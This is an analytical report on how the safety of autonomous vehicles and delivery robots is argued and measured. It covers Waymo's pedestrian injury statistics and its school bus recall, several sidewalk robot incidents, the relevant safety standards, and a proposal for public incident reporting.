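Critics have long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She thinks they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

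The most cited example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The independent adviser had not checked their work properly.

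SMIRK shows milder signs of the same problem. The researchers analyzed the results for children separately and found that they passed, but did not do the same for the construction worker, whose results failed. They also reported a pass under the looser of two limits. Both could be oversights. The verification team was separate from the developers but belonged to the same project, and three of the paper's authors decided that the final requirements-based system tests had passed.

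One reply is to make searching for flaws part of the method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Its developers held workshops with British defence officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany to find defeaters. For SMIRK, an obvious defeater would be that the monitor might reject people wearing clothes that were not in the training data. Testing this would have meant looking at each figure separately.

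Another reply is that developers without a safety case still rely on assumptions but don't have to write them down. Uber had no formal safety plan, so it never had to defend in writing the assumption that a single operator would keep watching the road. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case.

These replies are convincing if the reviewers are independent and can see the data. SMIRK's tables were detailed enough to reveal the problem with the construction worker, which the overall 3.2% alone would have hidden. This is a good reason to publish results by slice.

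### Policies without a separate detector

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS is for components built by offline supervised learning, in which developers train the component on a fixed set of labelled examples before deployment. Many newer planners are not built this way. Those trained by reinforcement learning produce their own data by acting in a simulator, so stage 3 would have to assess the simulator and its pedestrians instead of a fixed data set. The results from the simulator built from internet videos showed that the choice of pedestrians matters a lot.

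Gu and colleagues say that end-to-end driving systems, which use a single network, are becoming more common. Such a system may have no detector output to compare with a limit like 7% of images, so the trace from hazard to test result breaks at the third step. One solution is to set a requirement for the system's behaviour instead. The paired test in ReactBench-AD could provide evidence that a system meets it, but the models currently do poorly on that test, which would count against most claims of safety.

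Developers can still check these systems' data for missing situations. SMIRK's images show only one pedestrian at a time, so Gu and colleagues built on them to create a catalogue of 104 crossing situations that includes groups. Their software converts the movements in a video into a pattern like a bar code and looks for the closest match in the catalogue. In tests on real street video, it could identify groups that merged or split while crossing. A developer could use the software to count how often each situation in the catalogue appears in the training and test data, whether or not the system has a separate detector.

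## Waymo's pedestrian record and what the miles can prove

SMIRK has run only in simulation, but Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven far enough on public streets to compare its rate of pedestrian injuries with that of human drivers. It publishes the comparison on its website and updates it as new crash reports come in. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

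Over that distance, the cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in 93 over the same distance in the same areas, so the cars' count is 93% lower. Because seven is a small count, its 95% interval is wide, from 2.8 to 14.4. If the estimate of 93 is exact, that interval puts the reduction between about 84% and 97%.

A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 19 such crashes over that distance, so a 92% reduction means one or two for Waymo. A count that low could not rule out a true reduction of only 60% or 70%. The percentage has barely changed since then, but the evidence for it is much stronger. The two results aren't independent, because the newer total includes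 the earlier miles.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Matching the location matters because crash rates vary widely from place to place. Human drivers in the San Francisco benchmark are in 6.71 injury crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

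Waymo then weights the human injury rate in each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers injure one pedestrian per million miles downtown and 0.2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 0.36. If a robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving downtown, its fair benchmark is 0.68. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its researchers have found that crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if the cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

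The next adjustment accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so dividing the police count by 0.68 estimates the total. The 93 expected pedestrian crashes therefore correspond to about 63 in police records. Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer than 63, so the result doesn't depend much on this correction. The 32% is a national figure for all injury crashes, and the share may differ between cities.

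Waymo's own count comes from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order. Companies that operate automated cars must report crashes with even minor damage and every crash with an alleged injury. The reports give the severity of the worst injury but not the number of people hurt.

Both sides of the comparison count crashes regardless of fault, so a pedestrian hurt by walking into the side of a stopped Waymo car counts against Waymo. This rule keeps the company from excusing its own crashes. But Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that made no contact. If one of its cars startled a pedestrian into the path of another vehicle, the injury would not appear in the comparison.

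### Criticism and replies

Quartz's summary of a July 2026 Los Angeles Times report lists several reservations. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its research partners. Critics want more independent evaluation.

Waymo replies that its methods have been peer reviewed and that anyone can download the crash list, mileage and benchmarks to repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two outside analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they depend on Waymo for the crash reports and mileage.

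Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because injured people have a reason to file them. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of newer cars.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers drive. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the cars reduce injuries, but it doesn't settle how safe they should be.

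None of these objections seems large enough to overturn the pedestrian result, though the exact figure of 93% is harder to defend. Even at the top of the interval, 14.4 crashes, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers.

### Why deaths take so many more miles

Drivers in the United States killed roughly 7,100 pedestrians in 2024 while covering about 3.3 trillion miles, or one death per 460 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 55% chance of killing no pedestrians in 271 million miles. By the rule of three, a record without a pedestrian death over that distance would only rule out rates above one per 90 million miles, five times the national rate.

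The table lists how many miles a fleet would need to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human rate. The human injury rate is Waymo's local benchmark, and the death rates are national.

| Outcome | Human miles per event | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injury crash | 2.9 million | 9 million | 14 million |
| Death of any road user | 92 million | 275 million | 430 million |
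| Pedestrian death | 460 million | 1.4 billion | 2.2 billion |

Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would reach 1.4 billion miles in five to six years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. It may also need fewer miles than the table suggests, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads where few people walk. A benchmark for city streets would probably be higher, and it takes fewer miles to show that Waymo beats a higher rate.

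The well-known figure of 275 million miles in the second row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and measuring the pedestrian death rate as precisely would take about 44 billion. Their arithmetic still holds, but commercial service with paying passengers has made the smaller distances reachable.

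Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them in a category of serious injuries or worse, in which its cars had 95% fewer crashes of all kinds. It also points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% figure is the better test of emergency responses, because the driver who started a crash may only have needed to be sober and within the speed limit to avoid it.

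A large drop in injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but doesn't guarantee it. If a rare software fault caused a car to hit and kill a pedestrian at full speed once every 200 million miles, it would add only one or two crashes to Waymo's count of seven. Yet the pedestrian death rate from that fault alone would be more than twice the national average.

CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports an August death in Dallas in which, as in the Cruise collision, a different car hit the pedestrian first. Waymo's published comparison excludes this death because it stops in June and doesn't cover Dallas. If a later edition includes it, the death will count against Waymo regardless of who was at fault.

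### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front of it.

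The car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Unlike the Cruise car, this car stayed in place until a remote assistant had called 911 and directed it to the side of the road.

Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the company also said a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed.

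Waymo's reference model for such a driver is called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict") and represents someone who is sober and already looking at the danger. Engström and colleagues at Waymo described how it models response timing in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (2022), using human reactions in recorded crashes and near misses. The model measures response time from when events begin to contradict what a driver would expect, such as when a child appears from behind an SUV. It predicts a slower response when evidence of danger builds up gradually than when it appears suddenly. In a simulation, the modeled driver then brakes or steers at the predicted moment, and the simulation calculates the speed of any impact.

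If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the car has to start braking only about a quarter of a second before the human to hit the girl at 6 mph instead of 14. A human who reacted a tenth of a second faster than the model predicts would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second slower at about 16 mph. It is plausible that the car reacted faster, but the 14 mph estimate is much less certain than it looks when given as a single number.

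### Whether 17 mph was too fast

The comparison also assumes that the human was driving at 17 mph, so it tests only how well each driver responds once the child appears. A careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

By Waymo's own figures, its car would have stopped short of the girl if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17 and she had appeared at the same distance. Under steady braking, the distance a car covers is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. By the same rough calculation, the human driver in Waymo's comparison would have had to be going about 9 mph to stop in time. The true limits are somewhat higher, because a slower car also covers less ground before it starts to brake.

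The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A human driver could have taken any of these as a reason to slow down. But Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Near Santa Monica School* reports that police said the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard. Many human drivers would probably have passed the queue at 17 mph or more.

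NHTSA opened its investigation five days after the collision to find out whether the car had used "appropriate caution". It is looking at how the software is meant to behave near schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits and what it does after an impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and has not yet determined a probable cause. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. NHTSA has not announced a finding either.

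### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA, which opened an investigation that October, says the car passed close to students getting off.

The cause was a side effect of a software update. Waymo's cars have features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, an August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes misjudged it as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

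Waymo finished installing a fix for cars that failed to stop for school buses on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the company believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin school district officials had already counted at least five more violations after Waymo told them about a fix.

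A later case in Austin had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the car alone might have counted this as a success, since the car stopped and asked for help. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but that kind of audit can't show how often assistants give the wrong answer.

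Five human drivers passed the same bus, so human behaviour is not a high standard here. To test Peña's claim, Waymo would need to publish the share of stopped school buses its cars pass illegally and the equivalent share for human drivers on the same streets.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is confidential.

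This shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November. The repaired version was in use for much longer, while Waymo's weekly mileage grew from about two million miles in autumn 2025 to more than four million by March 2026. Most incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if it had made each encounter with a bus much safer. The January case suggests that some of the later incidents had causes the original fix did not address.

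Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it. The first incident in Waymo's recall report didn't lead to a citation. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

None of these incidents affects the pedestrian injury figures, because the cars didn't hit anyone. Waymo stresses in its recall report that there were no collisions, but the known cases are too few for this to be very reassuring. The Austin and Atlanta school districts together documented 25 illegal passes. If each pass carried the same independent risk of hitting someone, 25 passes without a collision would still be consistent with a risk as high as 11% per pass. The real risk is probably far lower, since the cars can still detect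 and brake for children. Estimating it from near misses would require the distance and timing of each pass.

### How field evidence enters the safety case

Waymo decides before release whether its cars are safe enough, with the aim of showing an "absence of unreasonable risk". It says its crash statistics are not meant to establish this. Its reviewers divide possible hazards among the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations, set acceptance criteria, and judge each new software version against those criteria. Waymo uses its safety case to check separately whether this review process is sound. In a March post, Waymo (2026) refers readers to a paper that describes the criteria. Waymo has published its method but not the full evidence for each release, so outsiders can't examine its results group by group as they can with SMIRK.

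Waymo collects evidence from the road after release. If the cars crash less often than expected, the company treats this as support for the process that approved them. If monitoring finds a new problem, Waymo can change the software and its tests.

The recall report shows this second path unusually clearly. On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then driven on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, a committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and by 17 November every car had it. A separate safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on 2 December to issue a recall.

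Waymo found the fault through monitoring before anyone was hurt. But the August release had passed the company's review with the fault in it, and the repair wasn't finished until eight weeks after the first known incident. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, which would have reduced the risk before new software was ready.

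Pedestrian injury rates reveal this kind of fault too slowly. At Waymo's current rate, a pedestrian injury crash happens about once every 39 million miles, so the fleet could easily have driven those 16 million miles without one. A safety performance indicator based on school buses would reveal the fault much sooner. In a safety case, 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would support the claim that the cars illegally pass at most one stopped bus in 1,000. The count would have to include cases in which the car stopped correctly and a remote assistant told it to go.

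## Sidewalk delivery robots: incidents without a common denominator

Outsiders can calculate an injury rate for Waymo because a federal order requires it to report crashes and the company publishes its mileage. That order covers road vehicles. Public information about sidewalk delivery robots comes mostly from lawsuits, videos and company statements, which rarely include enough detail to calculate a rate.

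### Tempe and Jersey City: two injury claims

A parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe says a robot from Starship Technologies knocked her down in autumn 2023, when she was 73. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), her lawsuit alleges that the robot crossed in front of her and then reversed into her as she walked behind it. She says she suffered a spinal fracture.

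The campus police report supports part of this. It describes the robot as "abruptly changing direction", a phrase the AI Incident Database repeats, and the officer recorded a cut on her arm. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) says the robot allegedly rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. KYMA's summary of the police report mentions a second reversal but no second impact. When the suit became news in July 2026, no court had decided who was at fault or whether the robot caused the fracture.

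Starship gave the police video from the robot. According to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, an employee also asked for the woman's details so that he could offer insurance information and promo codes. These details don't show why the robot reversed.

A 32-year-old man says an Uber Eats robot built by Avride cut in front of him as he cycled home in Jersey City, New Jersey, on 22 October 2025. 이 (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun that he claims a concussion and a broken collarbone and plans to sue. A witness saw him and his bicycle in the air. Avride confirms an incident between a cyclist and its robot but won't discuss details because of the legal proceedings. It says it programs its vehicles to follow traffic rules strictly. The collision is fairly well supported, but it isn't clear who had the right of way.

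Avride says on its website that its robot stops immediately if something unexpected appears, and that it never collides with people. But stopping doesn't always help a cyclist. If a robot rolls into the path of a bicycle that is 3 m away and travelling at 5 m/s, the cyclist reaches it in 0.6 s, and stopping there leaves the robot in the way.

### Chicago: two broken bus shelters

On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot broke the glass of another. Neither crash injured anyone.

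GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) includes both companies' explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says three sensors failed at the same time and the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. Coco's Carl Hansen says dull light hid the glass, and he attributes the crash partly to a remote operator's decision to steer around a post and through the shelter, not to a sensor malfunction.

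Kashani says that when one sensor fails, the others usually compensate, but several sensors can fail to detect clean glass at once. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that winter dirt makes glass easier to detect and rain can make it transparent again. A student in his laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which should be a better backup because sound doesn't pass through glass.

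Serve now slows its robots near bus shelters, and Coco has told its operators never to drive through one. These are sensible fixes, but they may not help with a glass door or a shop window.

### Tallinn: nine people the robot never touched

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot working for the delivery company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, in front of a city bus. The driver braked hard, but the bus hit the robot and pushed it along the road. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* reports that up to nine passengers were injured, according to the bus company. Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) reports that video from inside the bus shows the braking threw people to the floor or out of their seats.

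The bus company says the robot entered on a red light, citing the driver and other road users. Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, accepts that the robot misread the signals. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, he says that darkness and a lit billboard behind the lights may have confused it, that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from its position, and that its light sensor wasn't working properly. He adds that its decision may have been influenced by there being no approaching vehicles. This is hard to reconcile with the presence of the bus, unless the robot failed to detect it or misjudged its path.

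The two companies also disagree about what happened next. The bus company says the robot left before the police arrived, while Starship says it stayed for about ten minutes before asking its support team for help leaving the road. Both accounts could be true if the police took longer than that to arrive. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that Starship has rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigates. The entry does not link to any regulator or court document, and the police inquiry was still open in the days after the crash.

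### What minimum clearance misses

Robots can also obstruct people. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) shows a group of Coco robots crowding a sidewalk after several rerouted at once. The table compares this incident with the others by the minimum clearance between the robot and any pedestrian or cyclist.

| Event | Failure | Would minimum clearance reveal it? |
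|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2023 | Alleged contact while reversing | Yes, if the robot detected the woman behind it |
| Jersey City, 2025 | Contact with a cyclist | Yes, but perhaps with almost no warning |
| Chicago shelters, March 2026 | Undetected glass, and in one case an operator's decision | No, unless someone was close by |
| Chicago sidewalk, reported September 2026 | Obstruction | No, if people stopped or walked around |
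| Tallinn, October 2026 | Misread signal, then harm to bus passengers | No |

A log that also included the robot's clearance from vehicles would record the contact in Tallinn, but not the injuries. If the bus had stopped 1 m short of the robot, the log would show no contact, and the same passengers might still have fallen. The time to collision between the robot and the bus would have shown the danger, as would how hard the bus had to brake.

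Contact speed can also understate harm, because a slow push is dangerous to a 73-year-old mainly because it can cause a fall. Contact records should therefore include whether the person fell.

### What the mileage claims leave out

After the Tallinn collision, Aaviksoo told the German news agency dpa that Starship's robots had made 11 million deliveries and travelled 24 million km (15 million miles). The report, Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), doesn't give the number of collisions or injuries over that distance.

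He also said the robots had successfully passed this junction more than 4,000 times. With one failure in about 4,000 passes, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.12%, or one in 850. But if only 500 of the passes were after dark with the billboard lit, the limit for those conditions is nearly 1%. The clocks had gone back the day before the crash, so it was darker at 6 p.m. than it had been the previous Friday.

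Starship's 4,000 successful passes could also include earlier cases of the same mistake. A robot that enters on red when no vehicle is coming still reaches the other side safely, so Starship may have counted the crossing as a success unless someone checked the signals.

Coco said in CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town* that the crash was its first collision "with a structure like this" in more than a million miles. The claim doesn't cover collisions with people, bicycles or other kinds of structure. Most of those miles were outside Chicago, where Coco and Serve together covered nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

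A rate per mile also doesn't account for how many people a robot meets. Suppose two fleets each injure one person per million miles. One passes 40 people per mile on a campus, and the other passes two per mile in a suburb. The campus fleet injures one person per 40 million encounters and the suburban fleet one per two million, so the risk per encounter is 20 times higher in the suburb.

Human help makes these records even harder to interpret. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) explains that a person always monitors each Coco robot, while Serve's mostly drive themselves. Suppose remote staff take over once every ten miles, and one takeover in 500 prevents the robot from hitting someone. Over a million miles, they would prevent 200 collisions that would not appear in the records. If the company then gave each employee more robots to watch, the earlier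 collision rate would be a poor guide to the new risk.

The count also depends on what a company considers worth reporting. In CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, Serve says it has made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident". But a Chicago man says he tripped over a Serve robot in autumn 2025 and needed stitches. Serve told the Chicago Tribune that he had walked away with no visible marks and that the company later processed a claim for him. Without a definition of "serious", readers can't tell whether this case would count.

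Chicago's figures show how much an incident rate can depend on what counts as an incident. The two companies reported "just a handful" of safety incidents to the city in 2025. If that means five, the rate is one per 6,000 miles. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) says people had submitted more than 350 incident reports through a petition website by 8 December, or about one per 86 miles. The petition rate isn't a collision rate, because the reports come from a self-selected group and include blocked sidewalks as well as collisions. But the company reports probably leave out many of the problems residents notice.

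### Who collects incident reports

Washington, D.C. asks for more data than most operators volunteer. The code of the District of Columbia (2023) requires permit holders to report each robot's deliveries, the distance, duration and route of each trip, and any collision with "any form of traffic or property". It doesn't mention close approaches or remote interventions. The city can calculate a collision rate per mile from these records, but the public can't, because the transport department may not disclose them to anyone else, even in response to a freedom of information request.

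Chicago's transportation and business departments run the city's pilot and review monthly reports from both companies. According to Grocery Dive, officials planned in 2022 to check complaints submitted through 311, the city's service line, and to ask operators and food vendors for feedback. The city didn't create a 311 category for the robots until December 2025, a year after Coco's launch.

The incidents in the city's records include a robot in a canal and three that had been flipped over. These are mostly problems for the robots' owners. In March 2026, the petition's organiser was still asking the city to release its safety and accessibility data. By then, the petition's form had received about 850 reports, according to an article on longform.social. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council extends it, so the council may have to decide without a public collision rate.

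A lawyer interviewed by KYMA says Arizona law requires a person to monitor each delivery robot remotely and the operator to carry at least $100,000 of insurance. Neither rule specifies how well the robot must detect people behind it.

### Standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work around the public. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people, and ISO has worked on a revision to cover service robots more broadly. The 2014 edition requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risks from wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors. It doesn't set an acceptable collision rate or specify how to test a trained network, so manufacturers have to choose and justify both themselves.

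UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It covers fire, electric shock and batteries as well as hazards from movement. The part most relevant to navigation is whether protective functions keep working when a component fails. This leaves a gap for learned systems, which can miss clean glass or misread a signal even when every component works. ISO 21448 addresses hazards of this kind, but only for road vehicles. Compliance with UL 3300 is voluntary unless a law, permit or customer requires it.

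The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, is binding. It applies to machines placed on the market from that date, so it won't cover robots already on the streets of Tallinn. If a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an outside body must assess it before sale. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and area of movement. They must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Mobile ones need a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely.

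How much this will change depends on whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving", and on what counts as a safety function. A manufacturer might use a conventional laser scanner to stop the robot near obstacles and argue that the learned planner is not a safety component. Such a scanner could prevent many slow collisions with pedestrians, but it couldn't read the traffic lights in Tallinn. The decision records are also for the authorities, not the public.

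### A minimal public record

A useful public record could be short. Each month, an operator would publish the following for each city:

| Item | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles, hours and encounters, by daylight and darkness |
| Close approaches | Number below a common margin, with closing speeds |
| Contacts | Every contact with a person, vehicle or structure, with speed and whether anyone fell |
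| Other injuries | People hurt while avoiding the robot or because someone else did |
| Remote interventions | Total, and the number made to prevent a contact |
| Rule violations and obstruction | Crossings on red, and time spent blocking a path |

A city would have to define the margin and the start and end of an encounter, or companies' figures wouldn't be comparable. Some items also can't be taken from the robot's log alone, because a robot that misclassifies a red light as green will record a legal crossing. Someone has to check a random sample of crossings against video or the traffic signal's log.

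Recording every encounter with a pedestrian would take little storage. Serve sends out about 75 robots a day in Chicago. If each robot has 200 encounters a day and each encounter takes 100 bytes to record, the fleet produces 1.5 MB a day. Checking video for missed pedestrians takes more work, but a reviewer could watch 30 seconds of each of 3,000 randomly chosen encounters in 25 hours.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the cameras record people who never agreed to take part. Monthly totals by neighbourhood would reveal little about anyone's movements and wouldn't expose delivery routes. The operator could delete most of the video after extracting distances and speeds, keeping only the review sample and footage of serious events for a limited time. Injury reports are harder to anonymise, because neighbours may recognise the injured person from a date and a street corner. The public version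 could give only the month and district, while the regulator holds the details.

A careful operator that reports honestly could also look worse than one that misses or hides its contacts. A city could reduce this problem by comparing the reports with 311 complaints and insurance claims, and by auditing any operator whose record left out a known injury. Glendale, California, could try this soon. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that the city's council has approved a one-year pilot with two operators and 30 robots each, but the robots can't start until the operators agree to deployment rules.
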